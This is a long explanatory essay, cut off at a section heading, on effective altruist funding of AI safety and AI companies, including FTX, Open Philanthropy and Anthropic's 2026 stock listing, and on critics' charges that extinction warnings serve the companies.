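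For a long time, AI received only a small share of effective altruist funding. By 2022 Open Philanthropy had put $260 million into reducing the risks of advanced AI, according to MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism, where the far future counts a lot more*. GiveWell, drawing on many donors, directed over $187 million to malaria nets and medication in 2021 alone.

Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, came to AI safety through Yudkowsky's writing. He became a major donor to MIRI and co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute. By his own account, he funded $51 million of grants in 2024. Much of his wealth is now in cryptocurrency, and for each year from 2020 to 2024 he promised to give at least the value of 20,000 ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, at that year's lowest price.

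Other technology donors gave to the same organisations. MIRI's supporters have included the Thiel Foundation, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, and Ben Delo, who co-founded the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. In 2021 Buterin gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency that the institute valued in its accounts at about $665 million, far more than everything it had received before.

Sam Bankman-Fried said he had founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX to give away 99 per cent of what he made. His foundation started the FTX Future Fund in early 2022, and by June the fund had made 262 grants and investments. Recipients included an economist studying long-run growth, an academic working on AI alignment and a group doing legal research on AI and biosecurity. By September the fund put its total at more than $160 million, and Bankman-Fried was planning to give away up to $1 billion by the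 end of the year. He also financed a political action committee that spent $11 million supporting Carrick Flynn, a former researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, in a Democratic primary for Congress in Oregon, which Flynn lost.

At that time effective altruists thought of themselves as rich. 80,000 Hours estimated that donors had committed $46 billion to the movement's causes. Most of that was money a few people had said they would give at some point, and a large part of it was the value of the FTX shares held by Bankman-Fried and his colleagues.

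### The collapse of FTX

In November 2022 FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, and the exchange could not pay them because it had let Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research, use the money. The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November, warning grantees that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its promises. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Some organisations had already hired people or signed leases because they expected the promised money.

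Grantees who had already been paid faced the possibility of having to return the money. When a company goes bankrupt, the people who wind it up can try to recover payments it made beforehand, so that its creditors get a fairer share. This is called a clawback. Effective Ventures, then the legal parent of the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, agreed to return about $27 million, everything it had received from FTX in 2022. Smaller grantees had to decide whether to keep spending money they might have to return.

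Moskovitz was losing money at the same time, as shares in Meta, Facebook's parent company, fell by almost two-thirds in 2022. Open Philanthropy raised its standard for new grants on long-term risks. The movement, which had briefly had two very large donors, was back to one. Even before the collapse, Luke Kemp, a researcher at the Cambridge centre that Tallinn co-founded, had complained to *MIT Technology Review* that a few funders with a particular ideology selected for ideas they liked. "You have to speak that language to move higher up the hierarchy," he said.

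Bankman-Fried received a 25-year prison sentence in 2024. By then FTX's most valuable connection with AI safety was a block of shares in Anthropic.

### DeepMind and OpenAI

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do most of what people can do. Legg had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence. In August 2010, he and Hassabis spoke at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco, a conference run by Yudkowsky's institute, partly to meet Peter Thiel, who helped fund it. Yudkowsky introduced them at a party at Thiel's house, according to later press accounts, and Thiel's investment fund put about £1.4 million into DeepMind. Tallinn and Elon Musk also invested, and Tallinn joined the board.

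Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. The early investors, including Tallinn and Thiel, sold their shares in the deal, so any stake they have had in DeepMind since then has been through Google shares.

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit. Its backers, including Musk, Sam Altman, Reid Hoffman and Thiel, announced $1 billion in pledges, but it eventually collected only a fraction of that. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy granted it $30 million over three years. The grant gave Moskovitz and Open Philanthropy influence but no stake, since a grant to a nonprofit buys no shares. Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, took a seat on OpenAI's board. In its published explanation of the grant, Open Philanthropy wrote that it expected more benefit from the partnership than from the money.

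Open Philanthropy also disclosed its ties to OpenAI on the grant page. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela, who joined OpenAI the next year. Funders rarely publish such details on a grant page, and nearly everything critics now say about the grant comes from that disclosure.

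In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft, far more than Open Philanthropy's $30 million. Moskovitz, who had also donated early on, fell out with OpenAI's leaders as the company became more commercial. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, after his wife and brother-in-law left to start a competitor. Two other directors with ties to effective altruism, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, were among those who voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023.

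### Anthropic and its first investors

Seven former OpenAI employees, led by Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that they left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some former employees told her that personal conflict between Sam Altman and Dario Amodei also played a part.

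Some of Anthropic's founders were interested in effective giving long before they had much money to give. Jared Kaplan remembers a car ride with Dario Amodei, when both were doctoral students, in which they discussed which charities could do the most good. In 2010 Amodei wrote a guest post for GiveWell's blog about his previous year's donation. In it, he judged an adult's death "perhaps 2 or 3 times worse than an infant's death". *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that a former White House official recently cited that line as proof of the company's "insane beliefs".

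Tallinn led Anthropic's first investment round, which raised $124 million in May 2021. Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, also invested. Bankman-Fried led the next round in April 2022, when Anthropic had no product on sale. FTX supplied $500 million of the $580 million raised.

The three stakes had very different fates.

FTX's holding amounted to roughly 8 per cent of Anthropic, according to *Anthropic's S-1*, a page by Augment, a marketplace for private shares. The people winding up the exchange sold the holding in 2024 to repay customers. Fortune (2025) gives the proceeds as $884 million, but that figure covers only the first of two sales, and the second raised roughly $450 million more. Together the sales brought in more than twice what FTX had invested. The estate could have made much more by waiting, since 1 per cent of Anthropic's outstanding shares was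 worth about $11 billion at the listing price two years later, but customers who had lost their savings could hardly have been asked to wait.

Moskovitz and Tuna moved their stake in Anthropic into an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025. A spokesperson told *The New York Times* they wanted to avoid profiting personally. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Matrice Jacobine, 2026) quotes the newspaper's report that the stake was probably worth billions by the time of the listing, and that Moskovitz had once been a non-voting observer on Anthropic's board. He has worried on social media that the company, and AI generally, is moving too fast for society to control.

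Tallinn's current holding is harder to establish. A US company that goes public must name its directors, its top executives, anyone who owns more than 5 per cent of a class of its voting shares, and anyone who sells shares in the offering. It does not have to name a smaller investor who keeps his shares.

Larger investors soon provided most of the money. By October 2026 Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a prominent rationalist blogger's close reading of the company's stock-market filing. The two rounds that Tallinn and Bankman-Fried led, including other investors' contributions, make up half of one per cent of the amount raised. But they funded the company's first two years, when it had little other money. Google and Amazon, neither of which has any connection with effective altruism, are now the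 largest outside owners. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Google held about 14 per cent, under a contract that caps its share at 15 per cent, and estimated Amazon's stake in the mid-to-high teens.

### People who changed sides of the table

No company or charity publishes a count of people who move between effective altruist organisations and AI companies, so the evidence consists of individual cases. Some of the better-known ones follow.

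| Person | Earlier post | Later post |
|---|---|---|
| Holden Karnofsky | Open Philanthropy, co-founder | Anthropic, 2025 |
| Joe Carlsmith | Open Philanthropy | Anthropic, 2025 |
| Evan Hubinger | MIRI | Anthropic, 2023 |
| Allan Dafoe | Centre for the Governance of AI, Oxford | DeepMind, 2021 |
| Jan Leike | Future of Humanity Institute | DeepMind, then OpenAI, then Anthropic |
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI | Alignment Research Center, founder, 2021 |
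| Beth Barnes | OpenAI | METR, founder |

Christiano and Barnes went the other way, from a company to nonprofits that study or test AI for danger. This list over-represents senior people who write in public, so it shows that people have moved in both directions but not how many.

Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, describes his own move. He joined Open Philanthropy, a large funder, full time in 2019 and came to lead a team that examined the beliefs behind its choice of causes. One early summary of these hypotheses was "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." In November 2025 he went to Anthropic to help design the character of Claude, its AI model, and the written principles that guide it. He showed his post to the communications staff of both organisations before publishing it, though he says he was speaking only for himself. He thought his work at Anthropic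 could help to make AI safer. A critic can accept that and still object when someone who helped a funder decide how dangerous AI was goes to work for a company that makes it.

According to Nolan, most of Anthropic's early staff came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) recalls an office of about forty people when he started in late 2022. A recruiter had asked him to pledge two-thirds of his equity to charity, adding that all the founders had done so, and he could not quite tell whether the job depended on his agreeing. After a surprise evening of free sushi, one founder complained on the company chat that they were not there to get rich and would do better with rice and beans.

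Even then, not everyone had come for the same reason. When someone said at lunch that they were all there because they worried about existential risk, one of Vendrov's teammates replied that some of them just thought the technology was cool and wanted to build things with it. There was an awkward pause. Vendrov warns that he is reconstructing dialogue from memory and saw the company for only a few months, from a junior position, so his anecdotes are better evidence of its atmosphere than of its policies.

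### The stock-market listing

Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US law requires for such a sale, describes the company as a public benefit corporation. Delaware law requires the directors of such a corporation to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and against a stated public purpose. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

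According to the filing, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. The first five trustees, named by the company in 2023, included Christiano; Zach Robinson, who was then running Effective Ventures in the United States; and Neil Buddy Shah, a former managing director of GiveWell. On other matters, the seven founders control 50.1 per cent of the votes through a company they own, which holds one special share with no right to any profit.

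Those votes are separate from the founders' ordinary shares, so the founders can give away most of their wealth without necessarily giving up control. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders will in practice run Anthropic indefinitely, and that they and the employees can together overrule the trust. He also concludes that the trust looks like a sound governance body rather than one devoted to AI safety.

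Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company and some existing shareholders sold 980 million shares at $83 each, for a total of $81.3 billion, in the largest listing in history. Dario and Daniela Amodei each sold more than $280 million of stock in the offering, according to *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* (Dina 2026).

News reports valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion at the listing price of $83 a share, but that figure depends on which shares are counted. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) cites the prospectus's total of about 13.4 billion shares outstanding, which comes to about $1.1 trillion at that price. A valuation of $1.5 trillion requires about 18 billion shares, which must include shares that employees and lenders have a right to receive later. Both figures are legitimate, but mixing them makes the company's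 value appear to fluctuate.

### The pledges and the matched gifts

The seven founders have said they will give away 80 per cent of their equity. That share was worth $112 billion at the listing price, about fourteen times what Coefficient Giving has ever directed. These figures imply that the founders together held about $140 billion and would keep about $28 billion, an average of $4 billion each.

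Such a pledge is a statement of intent. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". But he expects AI donors to move faster than earlier ones, because they believe the technology's dangers and benefits will both arrive soon. The money may also go to causes that no effective altruist would choose. According to the US Treasury secretary, at least one founder will soon donate to the Trump Accounts, a savings programme for American children.

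Anthropic's employees have a much stronger incentive to give than an ordinary tax deduction provides. When an employee donates shares, the company donates more. It added three shares for every one that early hires gave, Olson reports, and roughly half of all employees take part in some form of matching. If an early employee gave a charity 10,000 shares, the company would add 30,000. At $83 a share, the charity would have $3.3 million, of which $830,000 came from the employee.

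The company makes these gifts in Class N stock, which has the same claim on profits as ordinary shares but almost no voting rights. Under the terms in the filing, these shares generally become ordinary voting shares when sold to an unrelated buyer, so a charity can sell them for cash like any others. Each new share slightly reduces the part of the company that existing shares represent, so other shareholders, including Google and Amazon, help pay for donations that Anthropic's staff choose. Weinberg reports in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the accounts Anthropic showed to prospective investors recorded these gifts as a large non-cash expense.

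Tax law adds to the incentive. UCLA Law's *Anthropic, OpenAI Tax-Exempt IPO Move to Stoke Congress’ Ire* explains that someone who donates shares can deduct their full market value from income and never pays tax on the gain. If a founder instead sold shares that cost almost nothing and are now worth $1 million, then donated the cash, the founder would owe tax on nearly the full $1 million. Several members of Congress have objected to the lost revenue. The benefit is the same for any donor whose shares have risen a great deal, whatever charitable cause they support.

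A week before the filing, Anthropic itself also committed 5 per cent of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to shareholders' approval (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). The board may add another 2 per cent each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. At the listing price, 5 per cent was worth between $56 billion and $75 billion, depending on the share count used.

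Anthropic wholly owns the fund, which is legally a company rather than a charity. Anthropic says it chose this structure so that it could give in different ways, such as making large donations to nonprofits or paying particular groups of people directly, including workers who lose out because of AI. The arrangement leaves Anthropic in control of the spending. Anthropic has promised not to use the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving in any country, but the promise does not cover other money belonging to the company or its staff.

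Estimates of the total are large but very rough. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe calculated in May that the leading American AI companies' valuations could add at least $37 billion a year to intended charitable giving. Even a small fraction of that would greatly increase the budgets of AI safety organisations, including some that test Anthropic's models or campaign about the laws it must obey.

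### When employees can sell, and the fall in the price

Most of this wealth is still in unsold shares. Companies that go public usually bar insiders from selling for a time, so that a surge of sales does not drive down the price. *MarketWatch* reports, citing the prospectus, that Anthropic is lifting its restrictions in stages.

| Date | Shares that become free to sell |
|---|---|
| First day of trading | Up to 315 million, held by current and former staff, consultants, and directors and officers other than the founders |
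| 15 December 2026 | Up to 303 million |
| 5 January 2027 | 303 million |
| 19 January 2027 | 353 million |
| 2 February 2027 | 353 million |
| Two trading days after the annual results | 1.7 billion |

Another batch of shares is released after each set of quarterly results until no restrictions remain. The later batches include investors' shares as well as employees'. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, so charities are not counting on much money before then.

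Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on the first day and closed at about $97. On 24 November they closed below the $83 listing price for the first time, at $81.91, after falling as low as $75.61 during the day, according to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Shares Sink Below $83 IPO Price*. Technology shares were falling generally, and Dina points out that other famous listings also fell below their offer prices, including Facebook's in 2012, which did so on the second day.

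The company's share price fell by about 16 per cent between the first day's close and 24 November, but some reports made the fall look worse. Nolan writes that the company's value slipped from $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day to closer to $1 trillion. The higher figure appears to include shares that employees and lenders are still due to receive, and the lower one to exclude them.

Each dollar off Anthropic's share price cuts the value of the founders' pledge by about $1.35 billion. Charities that expect gifts of Anthropic shares therefore have a financial interest in the company's success before they receive anything, as do employees who plan to give everything away. Some of them are nervous because they remember FTX. The comparison is imperfect, since FTX's money came from fraud and administrators could demand it back. As one person told *Transformer*, a charity keeps a gift of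 honestly earned shares even if the AI industry later collapses. But any shares it has not sold by then might be worth very little.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the employees with no link to effective altruism

OpenAI has made an even larger charitable commitment through the nonprofit that founded it, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation holds 26 per cent of the company, a stake Olson values at about $130 billion, and can appoint its board. It therefore controls OpenAI, at least on paper, whereas Anthropic's fund belongs to the company. When the foundation took its present form in October 2025, it said it would begin by spending $25 billion on health and on protecting society from AI's risks. Microsoft held about 27 per cent of OpenAI at that point. According to UCLA Law, OpenAI's founders have also pledged large amounts of their stock to charity once the company goes public.

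None of this OpenAI money came from an investment by effective altruists. Open Philanthropy's grant gave it a board seat for four years but no shares, so it made no money when the company's value rose sharply.

Google DeepMind has no shares of its own to pledge because Google's parent company, Alphabet, owns all of it. Alphabet pays DeepMind's staff partly in its own stock, whose value depends on advertising as well as AI. Individual employees may give as much as anyone at Anthropic, but DeepMind has no comparable company-wide pledge and no stock market listing that would turn many researchers into philanthropists at once. Google also owns 14 per cent of Anthropic, so it profits from the growth of two of the three companies.

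Nobody has counted how many people at these companies have no link to effective altruism, and the number would depend on what counts as a link. But Anthropic has grown so fast that it must have done most of its hiring outside the movement. It had about 5,300 employees at the time of its listing. If all forty of the colleagues Vendrov remembers from late 2022 were committed effective altruists and had all stayed, they would make up less than one per cent of the company today. If all 2,078 respondents to the 2024 EA Survey had gone to work at Anthropic, some 3,200 of its employees would still have come from somewhere else. The survey misses many members, so this comparison is only a guide to scale.

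Taking part in the donation scheme doesn't show that an employee is an effective altruist either. Roughly half of Anthropic's staff take part, and many people outside the movement give to causes such as hospitals and animal shelters. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each employ thousands more people, many of them engineers, salespeople and lawyers who probably don't see themselves as part of a philosophical movement. At Anthropic, the known links are concentrated among the founders, the early employees and the people who work on safety. The founders hold just over half of the shareholder votes.

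## The charge from AI ethics researchers that talk of extinction serves the companies

AI ethics researchers study the harm AI does now, such as discrimination, surveillance and exploited labour, and many of them think talk of extinction helps the companies responsible. The best known is Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who left Google in late 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of ever larger language models, the systems behind chatbots. Gebru says Google fired her, and Google said she had resigned. *Rolling Stone* later asked Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, about the risks that paper described. *Whose Safety?* quotes him calling the possibility that machines would replace humans "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination".

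At its strongest, the critics' argument runs like this:

1. People who made fortunes in technology pay for research into a danger that nobody has yet observed.
2. To explain the danger, the researchers describe a future AI that could outwit all of humanity.
3. This description flatters the product, since a machine that might end the world can surely handle a company's invoices.
4. Politicians, journalists and funders have limited attention, and whatever they give to extinction they take from wrongful arrests, underpaid data workers and surveillance.
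5. If the great danger is that a careless company builds the machine first, then careful companies become humanity's guardians, with a moral reason to build what they already wanted to sell.

Grant records show who funded the researchers, and publications show what they studied. The claim that warnings of extinction make AI products seem impressive, or make the companies look like guardians, is an interpretation, although experiments can test how audiences react to the warnings.

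The charge doesn't depend on anyone lying, but some critics do allege bad faith. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a 2023 event, Gebru says that companies which talk about superintelligence are deliberately obscuring the harm they do now. Her main example is Elon Musk, who signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a pause in AI development and, she says, announced his own AI company the next day. He had in fact registered the company about two weeks before the letter appeared and announced it in July, but the correct dates hardly weaken her example. Musk's motives, however, are weak evidence of the other signatories' motives. Gebru had known one of them, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, for years, and she explains his change of mind as something like a religious conversion.

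### Gebru on the money behind the race

Gebru (2022) argues in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'* that effective altruist money drives a race to build harmful AI in the name of safety. The essay appeared in Wired less than three weeks after FTX went bankrupt. She starts with OpenAI, whose stated mission was to make sure that advanced AI benefits humanity. Five years after it was founded, OpenAI released GPT-3, a large language model, and other companies hurried to build bigger ones.

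OpenAI had restricted users from sharing realistic faces made with its image generator. After Stability AI, a newer company, called such measures "paternalistic", OpenAI dropped the restriction. Money also went to academic research. FTX's charitable fund sponsored an AI safety workshop at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. The workshop advertised $100,000 in prizes for the best papers, a sum Gebru had never seen in any academic discipline.

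The grants and investments are real, and effective altruists paid for much of Anthropic's early work. The essay is less convincing about whose ideas drove the race. Gebru counts Musk and Peter Thiel among the movement's billionaires largely because each spoke at one of its conferences and because Musk called longtermism a "close match for my philosophy". She names no effective altruist behind Stability AI, and ordinary competition is enough to explain why OpenAI gave up its restriction. She shows that the movement helped to pay for some early steps in the race, but not that the race would have been slower without it.

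She isn't against AI as such. Her model of good practice is Te Hiku Media, which built language technology to help revive te reo Māori and licenses the data so that Māori people benefit first.

### TESCREAL and the argument from ancestry

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, later wrote a paper about where the wish to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) came from. They kept having to list the movements that people such as Nick Bostrom were linked to, so they coined an acronym, TESCREAL, for seven overlapping ideologies.

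| Letters | Ideology | Central idea |
|---|---|---|
| T | Transhumanism | Use technology to enhance human bodies and minds radically |
| E | Extropianism | The first organised transhumanist movement, from the early 1990s |
| S | Singularitarianism | Expect a machine that improves itself until it far surpasses people |
| C | Cosmism | Settle space and re-engineer the universe itself |
| R | Rationalism | Learn to reason better |
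| EA | Effective altruism | Do the most good possible |
| L | Longtermism | Give priority to the far future and the people who might live in it |

*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, introduces the 2024 paper, which traces the moral thinking behind AGI to eugenics. The argument begins with early twentieth-century eugenicists, who tried to change the population by influencing who had children. Some of them imagined creating a species superior to humans. From the 1970s, genetic engineering offered a faster method than breeding, and enthusiasts later added nanotechnology and AI. Modern transhumanists took up the eugenicists' ambition with these technologies, and people from their circles influenced DeepMind and OpenAI. Gebru was surprised by how direct the link was when she read Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term AGI and wanted to build it to create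 posthumans.

The links between transhumanism and eugenics are well documented, but it is much harder to infer from them what anyone believes today. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also introduced correlation and regression to statistics, and researchers now use both to detect discrimination. *Against TESCREALISM*, a blog post, accuses Torres of the genetic fallacy, which is rejecting an idea because of where it came from. That criticism seems right where the argument rests on origins alone, though eugenic origins are a fair reason to look for eugenic attitudes today.

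In the mid-1990s Bostrom wrote a racist email, for which he apologised in 2023. Nick Beckstead's 2013 thesis on the far future argued that saving a life in a rich country matters substantially more for humanity's future than saving one in a poor country, because people in rich countries tend to be more innovative and productive. He later added a note denying that he considers lives in rich countries intrinsically more valuable. These passages deserve the criticism they have received, but effective altruists who buy bed nets for poor countries are doing roughly the reverse of what Beckstead's argument implied. Holding ugly views about race also doesn't prevent a person from doing the AI industry a great deal of damage.

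The groups the acronym covers also oppose one another. Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, points out that it includes both Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants to halt AI development, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks that people who delay AI are responsible for deaths. Brennan concedes that the label helps outsiders notice assumptions the two men share, just as a medieval peasant would notice how much Republicans and Democrats agree about voting and free speech. Both men assume, for example, that the future will soon get very strange and that minds descended from ours should spread across the stars.

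At the Truthdig event, Torres answered that the two camps, which Torres calls doomers and accelerationists, want the same future of digital minds, immortality and space colonies, and differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone first. Gebru calls their utopia and apocalypse two sides of the same coin. In both stories, a small group has to save humanity by taking charge of AGI.

They also answer by narrowing the claim. Globaia's summary of the paper includes the caveat that not everyone associated with these ideologies holds all the views described. Torres told Sirius (2023), in *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, that transhumanists include democratic socialists and Mormons, and that the label is meant for the worst and now most influential part of the tradition. Torres also named profit as the other reason for the race to AGI, and has since said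 that effective altruists who care only about poverty or animals do not count as TESCREALists.

These answers make the acronym defensible as intellectual history, and Torres is probably right that Yudkowsky and the accelerationists once hoped for much the same future. They give less support to the charge that extinction talk serves the companies. If a government ordered Anthropic to stop training models, the order would hurt its shareholders even if the campaigners behind it also hoped to live forever.

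### Donors as saviours

The moral philosopher Alice Crary focuses more on what the communities leave out. *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (Crary, 2023) starts from an older complaint that effective altruism's method cannot detect injustice. Effective altruists compare single interventions, such as a medicine or a school programme, by how much wellbeing each produces, but Crary thinks understanding an injustice requires knowing the history and institutions that keep producing it. She argues that longtermism then adds so many future people to the calculation that present suffering looks small.

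Crary argues that longtermism is very convenient for donors, because longtermists do not ask how the economy made them rich or whom it harmed along the way, and invite them to see their success as a qualification for saving the world. Gebru makes the same point about Musk, who faced a large racial discrimination case over the treatment of his workers while longtermists encouraged him to think about the far future. Crary accepts that many longtermists, including donors, are sincere, because her charge is about the effect of their ideas.

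Crary's best evidence comes from popular books by Toby Ord and William MacAskill. When they discuss climate change, they focus on clean energy, international agreements and other measures that leave the economic system as it is, and they rank rogue AI as the more urgent danger because it is more likely to kill everyone. Crary describes their emphasis fairly. But MacAskill also writes that companies like Shell need to go out of business, which Crary dismisses as empty because MacAskill recommends pursuing this by donating to nonprofits. Many environmental campaigners depend on such donations, so this is a rather quick dismissal of evidence against Crary's argument.

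She also says that longtermism gets its money because it is compatible with the present economy, not because its moral thinking is good. But technology donors may equally have given because they already found powerful AI easy to believe in. Nobody has tested these explanations by comparing longtermism with a similar movement that attacked its donors' businesses. The nearest thing to a test is the case of Jaan Tallinn, the early Anthropic investor, whose Future of Life Institute was behind the 2023 pause letter. A pause could have hurt his investments, so his case is some evidence against her explanation.

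AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns for accountability in the use of AI, makes the commercial argument most neatly. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI − not on AGI and Longtermist Abstractions*, by Müller and Spielkamp, argues that the risk of extinction costs companies nothing in the near term, because either AI stays under control and profits are safe, or it escapes control and profits no longer matter. That is true of the risk itself, but warnings about it could cost companies money in the near term. A government that believed the warnings could delay or forbid a model, and investors would notice immediately.

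Müller and Spielkamp accept that long-term risks are real and that future people matter. But they object to multiplying experts' estimates of an unprecedented event by trillions of future lives, because this makes opinions look like measurements. They also suspect that the method favours dangers that are easy to model. For example, human rights abuses could weaken democracies until they can no longer cooperate against any large threat. Müller and Spielkamp consider this about as plausible a route to collapse as misaligned AI, yet longtermists give it far less attention. They admit that researchers have not yet established how common this bias is.

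Two journalists have written versions of the charge for a general audience. Adam Becker, who trained as an astrophysicist, argues in *More Everything Forever* (2025) that the space colonies and superintelligences in technology billionaires' plans are scientifically implausible and give them an excuse to neglect present problems. Shultz (2026) published *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* the night Anthropic's shares began trading. He complains that effective altruists think they know better than everyone else where their money should go. He also mocks the company's president, Daniela Amodei, for calling effective altruism an outdated term, since her 2017 wedding website said that she and her husband were "excited about effective altruism". The website suggests that she now plays down an old enthusiasm. But Shultz's dislike of rich people who trust their own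 judgement would apply to nearly any large philanthropist, as he concedes when he asks how this giving differs from the usual kind.

### Where the attention goes

Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025) compares the leading AI companies to colonial empires that take data, labour and natural resources from people with little power to refuse. Gebru cites Hao's earlier reporting on Kenyan workers who filtered disturbing material for ChatGPT. One said five months of the work left him in such a state that he lost his family. These harms are real, and the dispute is about whether talk of extinction draws attention away from them.

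*Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) reports critics' suspicion that elites dwell on extinction because it is the one AI disaster that would affect them as soon as it affected everyone else. This may explain who finds extinction gripping, but it doesn't measure how much attention the subject gets.

*Whose Safety?*, a paper from November 2026, used language models to classify the abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences held between 2020 and 2025.

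| | AI safety | AI ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in 2020 | 34 | 318 |
| Papers in 2025 | 1,282 | 1,213 |
| Share of all papers in 2025 | 6.4% | 6.0% |
| Abstracts that mention harm to people or social groups, 2020–25 | 11% | 78% |

The number of safety papers grew enormously, but the number of ethics papers also nearly quadrupled, and their share of all papers rose slightly. At the machine-learning and language conferences, however, the share of ethics papers fell to 4.2 per cent. Safety has overtaken ethics, but ethics has not shrunk overall, so these counts do not show that safety drives ethics out. They also cannot show whether ethics would have grown faster without the competition.

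The study also complicates the idea that donors are funding research into extinction. Nearly three-quarters of the safety papers were about how models work inside, how attackers can break them, or how to train them to behave as intended. Only 28 of the 2,182 dealt with scheming, control, dangerous capabilities or biological risks. Many safety researchers publish outside conferences, so the true share is probably higher. Still, if safety research serves the companies, work on making chatbots behave as intended may serve them better than any warning about extinction, because customers will pay for that.

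None of the safety abstracts named Black communities. This is partly because the study's definitions usually place social bias in language models under ethics, as its authors acknowledge. Several papers found that methods for removing toxic language harm speakers of African American English. It is more telling that the researchers presented this work as ethics, even though the harms are side effects of safety measures.

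The critics have stronger evidence in the companies' own rules. AI companies publish frameworks that define when a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. According to *Whose Safety?*, these frameworks concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and most have no threshold for discrimination. Nvidia's and Cohere's are exceptions. Most of the frameworks would not require a company to respond if it found that its model treated Black users much worse than white users. The frameworks reflect the priorities of AI safety researchers, but we can only guess whether companies would have promised more about discrimination if nobody had talked about extinction.

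### Whether AI is as capable as its builders say

Many of these critics think AI systems are much less capable than the warnings imply. Emily Bender, a linguist who wrote the disputed Google paper with Gebru, and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue in *The AI Con* (2025) that "AI" is largely a marketing term, and that people who promise paradise or predict doom exaggerate what the software can do. Torres told Sirius in 2023 that there was no obvious path from systems like ChatGPT to AGI, and offered to bet against a Singularity by 2045.

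AI ethics researchers had good examples at the time. In November 2022 Meta released Galactica, a language model that was supposed to summarise papers and solve mathematical problems. The public demonstration lasted three days, and in that time researchers got it to write an encyclopaedia-style article on the benefits of eating crushed glass.

That scepticism has held up poorly. By late 2026 AI systems had proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades, and they often finished programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. *Whose Safety?* is itself a more modest example. It used a language model for the first round of sorting abstracts, which would have taken one person about seven months of full-time work at a minute per abstract. The model made mistakes, and the paper checked samples of its work against a second model and a human reader, but still based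 its case on the results.

This evidence weakens the claim that warnings make the product look better than it is, because calling AI powerful is no longer much of an exaggeration. If the warnings still oversell AI, they do so by predicting that it will soon surpass everyone at everything. Torres may still win the bet, and the evidence does not prove that AI will escape human control.

Most of the critics' other concerns do not depend on AI being weak. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), including Margaret Mitchell, who also co-wrote the Google paper, argue that the emphasis on AGI makes it harder for researchers to choose well-motivated goals. That could be true however capable the systems become. Surveillance, lost jobs and the power of a few companies become more urgent concerns as the technology improves, and critics who insist that it barely works make those dangers harder to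 take seriously.

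## The charge that safety warnings are a bid for rules that shut out rivals

AI ethics researchers mostly want governments to regulate AI companies more. Investors, officials in the Trump administration and developers of open models also say that the safety movement serves the largest AI companies, but they fear the movement will bring too much regulation. The maker of an open model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download, run and alter it.

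Suppose a law required every AI developer to spend $10 million a year on safety tests. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of its revenue on them, while a start-up with $20 million would spend half. Developers of open models cannot recall a model once others have copied it. If the law also held them responsible for whatever others did with it, they could not comply however much they spent. The largest companies would then face fewer competitors.

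Voters have little sympathy for a company that wants protection from start-ups. The accusers argue that the safety movement helps such a company by supplying sincere people, many with no product to sell, who say the rules will save lives.

### Stigler, bootleggers and Baptists

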